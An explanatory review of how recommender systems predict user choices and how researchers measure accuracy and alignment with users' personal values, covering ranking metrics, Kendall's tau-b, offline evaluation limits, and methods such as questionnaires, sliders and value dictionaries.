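# Accuracy and value alignment in recommender systems, and whether knowing users' values can improve both

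## What recommenders predict, and what is meant by a user's values

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a particular person, such as books on a shopping site, posts in a social media feed, songs, films or job adverts. Engineers train most recommenders on records of what people have clicked, watched, bought or rated, and judge them by how well they predict what each person will choose next. More recently, researchers have asked whether a recommender should also serve its users' values, meaning the things they care about, and how doing so would affect the accuracy of its predictions.

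A recommender can predict a user's choices accurately without serving the user's values. Suppose a reader tells a news app that they want more science, but most evenings they tap on celebrity gossip. If the app fills the top of the screen with gossip, it will predict the reader's taps very well. Whether this serves the reader depends on whether the taps or the request better reflect what they value, and either could be misleading.

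### From clicks to a ranked list

A recommender starts from interaction data, the record of what users have done with items. Some of this data is explicit, such as star ratings and written reviews, but far more is implicit, such as clicks, purchases and time spent on a page. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a Delft master's thesis on book recommendation, describes the trade-off between the two. Ratings show clearly how much someone liked an item, but few people give them. Clicks are abundant but noisy, since people don't always like what they click on.

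A model learns a function, f(u, i), from these data. The function takes a user u and an item i and returns a number, the item's predicted relevance to that user. The system computes this number for each candidate item, sorts the candidates by it and shows the top of the list.

The most popular way to learn the function is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. Suppose Ana and Ben both rated the same four detective novels highly, and Ben also enjoyed a history of Venice that Ana hasn't read. The system recommends the book to Ana. It needs no information about the book's contents or why either of them reads. Many versions give each user and each item a short list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products to get the score. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the recorded choices. An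 entry may come to track a liking for dark plots, for example, but nobody assigns it that meaning. The method works poorly for new users, who have no history to compare.

Large platforms run the same steps on a bigger scale, and X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code to show how. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished feed back to its sources. Each time a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and models predict how the user will engage with each. Filters remove posts that are stale, already seen or unsafe. In the version that X (2026) described in May, one neural network takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, from liking a post to blocking its author. The score is a weighted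 sum,

S = Σ wₖ pₖ,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight that X gives it. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.

Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, even when the predictions stay the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and notes that X published weights in August 2026 that cut the reply weight to 5.0. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the reader in the example has a 10% chance of liking a gossip post and a 4% chance of replying to it, and a 40% chance of liking a science post and a 2% chance of replying to it. Under the 2023 weights, the gossip post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.59 and the science post scores 0.5 × 0.40 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.47, so the gossip post ranks first. If the reply weight drops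 to 5.0 and the like weight stays at 0.5, the gossip post scores 0.25 and the science post scores 0.30, so the science post ranks first.

Li and Gao point out that a platform forecasts the probabilities but sets the weights by its own judgement. So even a ranker that doesn't explicitly represent values reflects somebody's view of what matters. Outsiders can check only part of that view. Bekavac and Mayer found that the components that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection in the 2025 code. The reader's request for science did not enter the calculation under either set of weights.

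### Why behaviour became the target, and why a click is weak evidence

Behaviour is attractive to predict because platforms can collect it without asking users anything, and the predictions are easy to test. A researcher can take an old log, hide each person's latest choices, and check how high the system ranks the hidden items. The test needs no live users or survey, and a rival team can run it on the same log. Doting credits the standard accuracy metrics with making experiments comparable and speeding up the development of general-purpose algorithms.

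People have doubted this measure since at least 2004. *Where are the Values?*, a 2024 review of 183 papers on news recommenders by Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues, cites an example from that year in which a grocery shop recommends bananas. The recommendation will often be right, but it is useless because shoppers would have thought of bananas anyway. The gossip reader is a harder case because the prediction is correct and the person may wish it weren't.

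Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of crisps to illustrate the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. A guest at a party eats nearly all the crisps, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl without knowing whether the guest loves crisps or hopes that someone will take them away. The host could more safely refill a bowl of salad. A platform that treats every click as a sign of what the user wants is like a host who always refills the bowl, and it can make people worse off even if its only aim is to make them happy.

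In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and moves through a stream of items. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items waste its time. If p is zero, longer sessions mean happier users. If p is above zero, the user will on average sit through p/(1 − p) further items after the reflective self is done, which is one unwanted item at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.9. Session length increases both when content becomes more worthwhile (a higher q) and when it becomes more compulsive (a higher p), so a platform can't tell from session length alone which has happened. If p is high enough, the reflective self may decide that the visit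 isn't worth it and give up the platform altogether.

This argument is theoretical, and one could dispute Kleinberg and colleagues' choice to count the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. It doesn't fit someone who asks for science because it sounds respectable but thoroughly enjoys the gossip. Still, there is evidence that the gap exists outside the model. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked for them. In a much smaller study that comes close to the science-and-gossip case, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted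 high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to assemble a feed for an imaginary person, the participants built one they found more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The study excluded people who showed no gap, so the interviews are evidence of how people explain the gap, not of how common it is.

### From clickbait to human values

The history in *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) begins with clickbait. Early systems often ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded catchy headlines regardless of the content. Yahoo and Facebook responded by adding dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before coming back. Later, Facebook and others trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues find that designers repeatedly follow the same three steps.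 They identify a kind of content they want more or less of, create labelled data and a model to detect it, and adjust the ranking accordingly.

They object that this is slow and reactive, and that it favours the problems designers happen to notice. Fixing one problem can also create another. For example, optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks reduces clickbait but risks encouraging compulsive use. They want systems that learn values from the people affected. They suggest, among other things, showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking them, after some reflection, how well these matched their goals.

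A year later, some twenty authors from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify made the broader case in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). They take their definition of values from earlier work on design: "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They argue that listing harms to avoid isn't enough, because a system that optimises needs an objective, and "not engagement" isn't one. They also warn that values conflict. Entertaining posts may please a person now when informative ones would do more good later, and respecting privacy may mean forgoing a useful inference about someone's health. Their list of relevant values, refined with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit alliance, includes well-being, transparency and free expression. The list is useful to designers,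 but it covers several quite different kinds of thing.

### Four meanings of "values"

In research on recommenders the word has at least four senses, and a reader who mixes them up will misread a good many results.

One meaning of "value" is business value, such as revenue, profit and subscriber retention. Confusingly, "value-aware recommender system" often refers to this meaning, as Bauer and colleagues note, while papers on fairness or privacy seldom use the phrase.

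"Values" can also mean the qualities that designers want a system to have, such as diversity (a list whose items aren't all alike), novelty or fairness. Bauer and colleagues counted 40 values in the news literature alone, and found that researchers often proposed an algorithm to promote one of them but tested only the algorithm's accuracy. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) settled on five after discussions with experts and users: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. Accuracy is part of recommendation quality, so in this sense it is itself a value. Users can have opinions about these qualities, such as how varied a list should be, but Doting argues that these are still opinions about the system, and different from the aims that motivate people in the rest of their lives.

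Stated preferences are what people say they want to see or were glad to have seen, such as "more science" or "this post was worth my time". They concern items or kinds of item, and they may change with mood or circumstance.

Personal values are broader and more lasting. Most researchers who study them in recommenders use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. He defined values as beliefs about desirable ends that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Schwartz identified ten values using samples from 20 countries. Everyone attaches some importance to all ten, but people rank them differently.

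| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of those close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids harm to others or breaches of norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and beliefs | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
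| Power | Status, and control over people or resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by accepted standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment | Between its neighbours |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought, creativity, exploration | Openness to change |

The ten values form a circle, so self-direction, at the bottom of the table, is next to universalism, at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who seeks power will often find that achievement serves the same end. Values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, so a choice that serves universalism tends to work against power. Later tests reproduced the circle with high consistency across cultures. A 2012 revision distinguishes 19 values, including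 humility, and recent studies use both versions.

A user's personal values and stated preferences are related, but neither determines the other. A reader who asks for science may value self-direction and want to explore, or may value achievement and want to excel at work. Another reader who wants to explore might ask for travel writing instead. A system therefore has to learn each separately, through questionnaires, analysis of what people write, or questions about particular items.

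Doting gives reasons to think that ordinary recommenders may already have much of the information about users' values that would help predict their choices. Values influence what people consume, and people who share values tend to behave alike, so collaborative filtering could group them together without modeling values. A separate value profile would then add little, except perhaps for new users. But people also react to what they dislike. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that scored the feeds of 715 X users against their own rankings of Schwartz's 19 values. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values. If people can engage with posts that conflict with their values, a value profile contains information that a click history lacks, though it may be a better guide to what people want than to what they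 will click.

Serving users' values lowers measured accuracy whenever the system replaces a gossip story the reader would have tapped with a science story, because accuracy is measured by taps. When two items are about equally likely to be tapped, though, the system can choose the one that better suits the reader's values with almost no loss of accuracy. Bauer and colleagues report that Lu and co-workers, in an experiment on a news recommender, made the recommendations fresher and more timely without any loss of accuracy. This is somewhat encouraging, but freshness was an editorial aim, and readers' own values may be harder to accommodate.

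## How ranking accuracy and value alignment are measured

Researchers need to measure both accuracy and value alignment to find out whether a recommender can serve its users' values without losing accuracy. The accuracy metrics are well established, and their main weakness is the data used to calculate them. The measure of value alignment is newer, and one flaw is that a list of recommendations can score well above zero even for someone it wasn't made for.

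### Scoring a ranked list

An offline test scores a system on past choices that were hidden from it, and an item counts as relevant if it is one of those choices. When the data contain star ratings, researchers also set a minimum rating. Doting, for example, counts a book as relevant if the reader gave it four or five stars out of five.

Suppose a system shows a reader five books, and the first and third are the only relevant ones. The simplest metric is recall at K, the share of all relevant items that appear in the top K places. Recall at 5 is 1, and recall at 2 is 0.5. Recall ignores the order of items within those K places, unlike the three metrics below.

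The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the place of the first relevant item. Averaging it over all users gives the mean reciprocal rank,

MRR = (1/|U|) Σ 1/rankᵤ,

where |U| is the number of users and rankᵤ is the place of user u's first relevant item. The example list scores 1. It would still score 1 if the other relevant book dropped from third place to fifth, since only the first hit counts.

Average precision uses every hit. At each place i that holds a relevant item, one works out P(i), the share of the first i items that are relevant, and then averages these shares:

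AP = (1/R) Σ P(i),

where R is the number of relevant items and the sum runs over the places that hold one. The example list scores (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of AP over all users.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also uses every hit, but gives less credit to hits further down:

DCG = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), NDCG = DCG / IDCG.

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the item in place i. If items are either relevant (1) or not (0), a relevant item adds 1 point to the DCG in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third and 0.43 in fourth. IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking has an NDCG of 1. The example list has a DCG of 1 + 0.50 = 1.50. The best order would put the two relevant books first and second, for a DCG of 1.63, so the list's NDCG is 1.50/1.63 = 0.92.

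Suppose the system then reorders the same five books, perhaps to suit the reader's values, and the two relevant ones end up second and fourth.

| Metric | Relevant books at 1 and 3 | Relevant books at 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Three of the four scores fall sharply, even though the reader sees the same books either way. Scores in real tests tend to be much lower than these, because the system has to find a few hidden items in a large catalogue. Doting's algorithms chose from 25,475 books, and none reached an NDCG of 0.03 over the top ten places.

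When relevance is marked only as yes or no, all of these metrics give an irrelevant item a score of zero, whether the reader would be indifferent to it or repelled by it. Replacing one irrelevant book with another that better suits the reader's values therefore does not reduce accuracy.

### Why a smaller rating error can mean a worse ranking

Early researchers had a different aim, which was to predict the exact rating a person would give an item. They measured the typical size of the miss with the root mean squared error,

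RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (r̂ − r)² ),

where r̂ is the predicted rating, r is the real one and n is the number of ratings. Lower is better.

A model can predict ratings more accurately than another and still rank items worse. Suppose a reader gives a novel 4 stars and a biography 3. One model predicts 5 and 2. Each prediction is off by a full star, so its RMSE is 1.0, but it correctly ranks the novel first. A second model predicts 3.4 for the novel and 3.6 for the biography. Each prediction is off by only 0.6, so its RMSE is 0.6, but it ranks the biography first. This can happen because RMSE depends on the size of each error, not on whether the errors reverse the order of two items.

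Recommender users see the order of items but seldom the predicted ratings. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, give this as the reason the field moved from rating error to ranking metrics such as NDCG. For the same reason, a study that reports lower rating error after adding users' values hasn't yet shown that people would get better lists.

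### Comparing two value profiles

Measuring alignment requires a value profile for the user and another for the recommended list, each with one score per value. Doting derives the user's profile from the words in their reviews and the list's profile from the descriptions of the recommended books. Each score measures how strongly a value stands out relative to the others in the same text, so Doting compares the order of the values, not the sizes of the scores.

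The tool for this is Kendall's tau-b. It takes every possible pair of values and checks whether the two profiles put them in the same order:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + T)(P + Q + U) ).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both profiles, and Q is the number in opposite orders. T is the number of pairs tied only in the user's profile, and U is the number tied only in the list's profile. The result ranges from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to +1, when the two are identical.

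If a user ranks four values A, B, C, D, there are six pairs to compare. A list that ranks them B, D, A, C has three pairs in the same order as the user (A before C, B before C and B before D) and reverses the other three. With no ties, tau-b is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. A second list that ranks them A, C, B, D reverses only B and C, so tau-b is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Ties are common because all values missing from a text get the same score. If a list puts A first and B second but contains no words for C or D, five pairs agree and one ties, giving 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91.

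Schwartz's ten values make 45 pairs. Doting's four ordinary algorithms averaged a tau-b of 0.24. Ignoring ties, that means about 28 pairs agreed and 17 did not. Doting calls a tau-b of 0.10 to 0.30 weak agreement, 0.30 to 0.50 moderate, and above 0.50 strong.

Tau-b treats all pairs alike, so swapping a user's two most important values lowers the score as much as swapping the two least important, though the first mistake presumably matters more to the user. Pooling all the descriptions into one profile also discards the order of the books, so moving the best-matching book from tenth place to first leaves alignment unchanged. Pooling also means that a list could match a user's profile overall even if no single book on it does.

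### The missing comparison with strangers

A list chosen without regard to its reader will probably have a tau-b above zero, because people's value profiles probably aren't scattered at random. If most people rank kindness above power, and most book descriptions mention kindness more than power, then almost any list will match almost any reader's ranking of that pair.

Psychologists met this problem when they compared personality profiles. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, separated the similarity that comes from both profiles resembling the average from the similarity that is distinctive to the pair. Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, explain how to average everyone's profile to get a normative profile, then subtract it from each individual's. The result is a distinctive profile, which shows how the person differs from the average.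 Borkenau and Leising conclude that most of the agreement between any two raw profiles probably comes from the average they share. Their evidence concerns personality traits, so the shared part could be larger or smaller for values.

The correction can reverse a result. In this invented example, the numbers are mentions per 10,000 words, and reviews and book descriptions happen to have the same average.

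| Value | Average text | Reader's reviews | Recommended list | Reader minus average | List minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 40 | 35 | 46 | −5 | +6 |
| Self-direction | 30 | 29 | 32 | −1 | +2 |
| Power | 20 | 25 | 13 | +5 | −7 |
| Tradition | 10 | 11 | 9 | +1 | −1 |

The four values rank in the same order for the reader and the list, so the raw tau-b is 1. But this reader writes about power more than most people do, and the list contains less of it than most lists do. Subtracting the average makes the two orders exact opposites, so tau-b becomes −1.

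Centring scores on each person's own average, as researchers often do, doesn't solve this. *Perceived Value Similarity With Important Others*, a study of young adults, subtracts each person's mean rating from their ten value scores before comparing ranks, and Doting does something similar with word counts. This corrects for a general habit of rating everything highly or using many value words. But subtracting the same amount from all ten scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change tau-b. The fix is to subtract the sample's average for each value separately. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* does this before comparing partners' ways of handling emotion, using separate averages for men and women. For recommendations, one would subtract the average reader's scores from each reader's and the average list's scores from each list's, since reviews and book blurbs are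 different kinds of writing.

A simpler check is to assign each unchanged list to a randomly chosen reader, compute tau-b, and repeat many times. If readers' own lists scored 0.24, very little of that score would reflect personalization if the reassigned lists averaged 0.20, but all of it would if they averaged zero.

Doting compares versions of each algorithm with and without value profiles, which doesn't settle how much of the alignment is shared across readers. The published averages suggest that the shared part could be large. Doting sorted the readers into two groups by their values, and both groups put tradition last and security second to last. The average recommended list also put tradition last. If the two groups are combined into one typical reader, the tau-b between that reader's profile and the average list is about 0.3, higher than the 0.24 for real readers and their own lists.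 This doesn't prove that the alignment is all shared, because averaging smooths out noise and so tends to raise agreement, but it makes a tau-b of zero a doubtful baseline.

If nearly everyone cares about kindness, a list full of books about kindness will suit nearly everyone, but a shop could give all its customers that same list without knowing anybody's values. A rise in tau-b after a system receives users' profiles is therefore ambiguous, because the lists may have moved closer to each reader's values or only closer to the average reader's.

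### What stored choices leave out

Accuracy metrics test recommendations against each user's own hidden choices, rather than those of strangers. However, a user's hidden choices are an incomplete record of what they would like.

A typical user has seen only a small part of the catalogue, but Otero and Parapar point out that evaluations usually count every item without a recorded response as irrelevant. If a system recommends a book that the reader would have loved but never came across, it gets no credit, just as if the reader had hated the book. The assumption is often right, because people do ignore items they don't want, but its errors favour systems that recommend popular items. Those items have collected more clicks and ratings, so they are more likely to be among the user choices withheld for testing.

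Earlier recommendations also shape the record. Suppose a news app has shown a reader mostly gossip for a year. The reader's hidden taps will mostly be on gossip, since there was little else to tap. If a new ranker puts science at the top because the reader asked for it, it will score lower on the test, even if the reader would have gladly tapped on those stories. A fall in offline accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people would dislike a value-based list. It isn't evidence that they would like it, either, because the log doesn't show what they would have done.

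Few academics have access to a live platform, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes, so most still rely on offline tests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of systems that try to match the mix of items in a list to the mix of a user's interests, found that 88% of studies used offline tests, 8% used user studies, and only one paper reported a live experiment.

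### How well offline scores predict anything else

A few datasets let researchers check offline tests against fuller information. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders in about a hundred configurations and ranked them twice, first by a standard offline test and then by much denser feedback from users. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, where zero would mean that the offline test picked the better of two systems no more often than chance.

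For films, the denser feedback came from 51 MovieLens users, who said how interested they were in watching films from a pool of several algorithms' recommendations. The best offline design reached a tau of 0.29 when systems were judged on putting films of great interest in the top ten, and 0.43 for the top hundred. This means it ordered about 65% and 71% of pairs of systems correctly. The system that did best on users' stated interest ranked no higher than 23rd under any offline design.

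The results for short videos were worse. The KuaiRec dataset, from the Chinese platform Kuaishou, includes 1,411 users who watched almost all of 3,327 videos, so there is hardly any missing feedback. Every offline design that Parajuli and colleagues tried gave a negative tau, from −0.17 to −0.59, so a developer who picked the offline winner would usually have picked the worse system. The set-up may explain some of this. Parajuli and colleagues couldn't split the KuaiRec data by time, and they treated the share of a video that someone watched as a rating, which may have handicapped some models. They didn't test how much either mattered.

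*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also used KuaiRec, with different models, and reported a slightly positive tau of 0.14 for NDCG over the top 20 places. On Coat, a small dataset in which 290 shoppers each rated 16 randomly chosen garments, the tau was −0.57 over the top three places. The two teams got opposite signs on KuaiRec, but the usual test was not a good guide in either case.

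Que and colleagues propose using a large language model to fill the gaps. The model infers a user's tastes from their history and judges whether each recommended item fits. Replacing the hidden choices with these judgments raised the tau from 0.14 to 0.50 on KuaiRec and from −0.57 to 0.64 on Coat. Otero and Parapar similarly use a language model to judge items that the user never rated. This could make offline tests fairer to unfamiliar items. But the model still relies on the user's past behavior, so it may infer that a reader whose history is all gossip wants gossip.

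None of these comparisons measures satisfaction directly. The MovieLens users said what they would like to watch before they had watched it. KuaiRec records how much of each video people watched, which is also a measure of behaviour, and someone may watch a video twice and still regret it.

Live results are more encouraging, at least for platforms that want clicks. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a two-week experiment on the German shopping site OTTO, with about 26.5 million impressions. Wilm and Normann trained one model to predict both which products people click and which they go on to order. They then split users at random into five groups, each of which received a different balance of the two goals. A 1% rise in offline recall over the top 20 places went with a 0.9% rise in the live click-through rate and a 0.2% fall in the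 share of clicks that led to an order, although total sales still rose.

Hidden clicks predicted live clicks well, at least among five settings of one model. But settings that scored higher on hidden clicks had a lower chance that a click would lead to a purchase. To predict purchases per click, Wilm and Normann needed a second offline metric based on orders. The same reasoning applies to values. A platform that wants to predict whether people will be glad they saw something probably needs data on whether they were glad.

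### Reporting a trade-off

Most studies report a trade-off as two percentage changes, such as alignment up 20% and accuracy down 10%. These are easy to read and make metrics on different scales look comparable, but they depend heavily on the starting points. A fall in NDCG from 0.010 to 0.009 is a 10% loss, and so is a fall from 0.50 to 0.45. Percentage changes in tau-b are even harder to interpret, because it is uncertain which score should count as zero. Suppose alignment rises from 0.25 to 0.30, a gain of 20%. If strangers' lists score 0.20 both before and after, the personal part has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. If the strangers' score has also risen, from 0.20 to 0.25, the personal part is still 0.05.

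The systems being compared must also be alike in other respects, such as training time. Doting found that training one algorithm for longer, with no information about values, raised its tau-b from 0.27 to 0.34. If the value-based version had been trained for longer than the other, the resulting gain in alignment would have looked like a benefit of knowing users' values.

A curve shows more than even a fair pair of percentages, which describes only two systems. To draw one, the researcher builds several versions that put different weights on accuracy and alignment, then plots each version's accuracy against its alignment. The invented figures here show alignment after subtracting the strangers' score.

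| System | NDCG | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranker | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Small weight on values | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Large weight on values | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Rival value-based method | 0.21 | 0.14 |

For anyone who cares about both goals, the small weight is better than the ordinary ranker because it gives more alignment at the same accuracy. The large weight beats the rival method on both goals. The small and large weights therefore form the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which one goal cannot improve without the other getting worse. Moving from the small weight to the large one lowers NDCG by 10% and raises alignment by two thirds. Whether that is worth it depends on how much one cares about each goal.

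The large weight produces slightly more alignment than the rival method, with a third of the accuracy loss. A paper that compared only the rival method with the ordinary ranker would omit this result. It would report that alignment rose by 180% and accuracy fell by 30%, and its readers might conclude that serving users' values requires a large loss of accuracy.

Drawing the curve can take a lot of computation if each point needs its own model. Wilm and Normann avoided this by making the balance between the goals an input to the model. During training, they varied the balance at random and weighted the two kinds of error to match, so one model learned to cover the whole range. They could then choose a point on the curve for each group of shoppers without retraining. Any such curve covers only the systems somebody has tried, and a better method can push it outward.

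## How a system finds out what a user values

A recommender needs a profile of a user's values before it can serve them. The platform can ask the user directly, through a questionnaire or a set of sliders, or it can infer the profile from what the user has written, by counting words or with a language model. Asking produces better profiles, but few users will go to the trouble. Inference works for anyone who has written enough, including people who would have refused to answer questions.

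### Questionnaires

Researchers who use Schwartz's theory have two standard questionnaires. The older one, the Schwartz Value Survey, asks people to rate the importance of each value. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less abstract. It describes a person, such as someone who thinks everyone in the world deserves equal treatment, and asks respondents how similar they are to that person on a scale from 1 to 6. A short version has 21 items for the ten original values, and a longer one has 57, three for each of the 19 values in the revised theory.

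Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used the long version to collect profiles from 959 Americans. They averaged each person's answers for each value, then subtracted that person's average across all the values. Someone who answers 6, 5 and 5 on the three tolerance items and averages 4.3 across all the values gets a tolerance score of 5.3 − 4.3 = +1.0.

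People's answers to values questionnaires agree well with what others notice about them. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, by Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, cites a study in which people's own value profiles correlated at 0.80 with profiles that someone close to them had filled in on their behalf, and at 0.66 after the researchers subtracted the average profile. This makes questionnaires the best available standard for judging other methods, but they are imperfect. People may give the answers they think others will approve of, or may be wrong about themselves, as *From Affect to Values* (Chen and Ye, 2025) points out. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) also reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people towards values that concern their own interests, so a questionnaire taken straight after such a conversation might not capture someone's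 lasting priorities.

### Sliders

Sliders are quicker, and users can change them at any time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) showed users of X their own feed next to 19 sliders, one for each value. Each slider ran from −1 (less of this) to 1 (more of this) in steps of 0.25, and the settings formed the user's profile.

Forty-seven of the participants could move all 19 sliders. Their settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their scores on the 57-item questionnaire, and the correlation was positive for 94% of them. These figures may be slightly high, because everyone had filled in the questionnaire before touching the sliders and may have tried to be consistent.

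A person's questionnaire answers and slider settings can differ without either being wrong, because the questionnaire covers what matters to them in life and the sliders set what they want in a feed. Someone who cares a lot about achievement may not want to read about strangers' promotions. The slider setting is arguably more useful to a recommender, but it is closer to a stated preference than to a personal value, and a setting chosen for a social feed may not apply to a bookshop.

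### Counting value words

Many people who would never answer a 57-question survey have written reviews or posts, and a system can estimate their values by counting the value-related words in them. This method assumes that people refer more often to the values they consider more important. The first value dictionary for Schwartz's theory had only three words per value, and *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* notes that it therefore detects very little in everyday language.

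The Personal Values Dictionary is much larger, with 1,068 words in the published version and, by Doting's count, 1,080 in the version used for the Delft thesis. Ponizovskiy and colleagues gathered candidate words from an existing map of value terms, Schwartz's questionnaires and the 20,000 most common words in a large web collection. Expert raters assigned each relevant word to exactly one of the ten values, which left 2,570 words. The team then kept only those that tended to appear alongside other words for the same value in at least two of four large collections of text. The dictionary includes words for the absence of a value as well as its presence. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, on the theory that people who care about safety mention danger too.

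One of Doting's worked examples scores a review of a children's book about a boy who discovers poetry. The review contains seven words from the dictionary. "Shyness" and "familiar" count towards conformity, and the other five words count towards tradition, benevolence, universalism, stimulation and achievement, one for each value. Conformity's share is therefore 2/7, or 0.29, those five values have 0.14 each, and the remaining four have zero. Subtracting the average share of 0.10 gives conformity 0.19, the five values 0.04 each and the remaining four −0.10 each.

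Conformity therefore scores highest among the reviewer's values, mainly because the review describes Jack as shy. The tradition point comes from the word "god" in an aside where the reviewer regrets a choice of adjective, and the universalism point comes from "understand" in a sentence about Jack not understanding a poem. One review is far too little text, and Doting pools everything a user has written before scoring it. Pooling helps if such errors are random, but not if they recur because the user reads a lot of books about shy children.

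### The centring formula in the Delft thesis

The formula that Doting prints doesn't match this example. With fᵥ as the frequency of words for value v, it reads

Sᵥ = fᵥ − Σ fⱼ,

which subtracts the total frequency of all value words. The accompanying text says that each profile averages zero, and that is true only if one subtracts the mean:

Sᵥ = fᵥ − (1/10) Σ fⱼ.

The printed version seems to come from Ponizovskiy and colleagues, who describe the score as the frequency of words related to one value minus the frequency of all value-related words.

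For rankings, and so for tau-b, the difference is harmless, since both formulas subtract the same number from all ten scores. Cosine similarity is another matter. It measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction,

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²),

and it changes when one adds or subtracts a constant.

In an example with four values, one reader's shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another's are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so their priorities are reversed. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 from each share gives (0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15) and (−0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15), which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the total of 1 instead gives (−0.6, −0.7, −0.8, −0.9) and (−0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6), which have a cosine of 2.20/2.30 = 0.96, so the two readers look almost identical despite their opposite priorities.

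The problem is worse with ten values, because subtracting the total from the shares gives any two profiles a cosine of at least 8/9, or 0.89, whatever the two people wrote. This matters because one of Doting's algorithms uses cosines to find readers with similar values. The worked examples all use the mean, so the printed formula is probably an error, but only the code could confirm this.

### How well word counts match self-reports

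Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared the dictionary's scores with answers to the Schwartz Value Survey in two groups. In the first, 767 people had written one essay about their values and another about their past week. Their scores correlated with the matching survey answers for seven of the ten values, at 0.12 to 0.31. In the second group, of 1,339 Facebook users, the scores correlated with the answers for six values, at 0.10 to 0.16. The researchers call the agreement small to moderate. Even at the highest correlation, 0.31 for tradition, word counts account for only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers.

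In both groups, people's use of words about power, security and conformity did not predict how much they reported holding those values. People who used more words about power or security tended to report valuing self-direction, and people who wrote more about benevolence tended to report valuing conformity. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that social pressure is the cause, since kindness is a conventional topic and writing openly about power takes some independence. If so, a longer text won't fix the problem, because the same pressure affects all of it.

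They also compared whole profiles, and here the overlap with the average person makes a large difference.

| Source of the profile | Correlation with the person's own survey profile | After removing the average profile |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts in essays | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Word counts in Facebook posts | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Ratings by someone close | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The right-hand column matters for a recommender because a recommender has to tell users apart. The figure there is 0.10 for ordinary posts, which are closer to the data a platform has than essays about values are.

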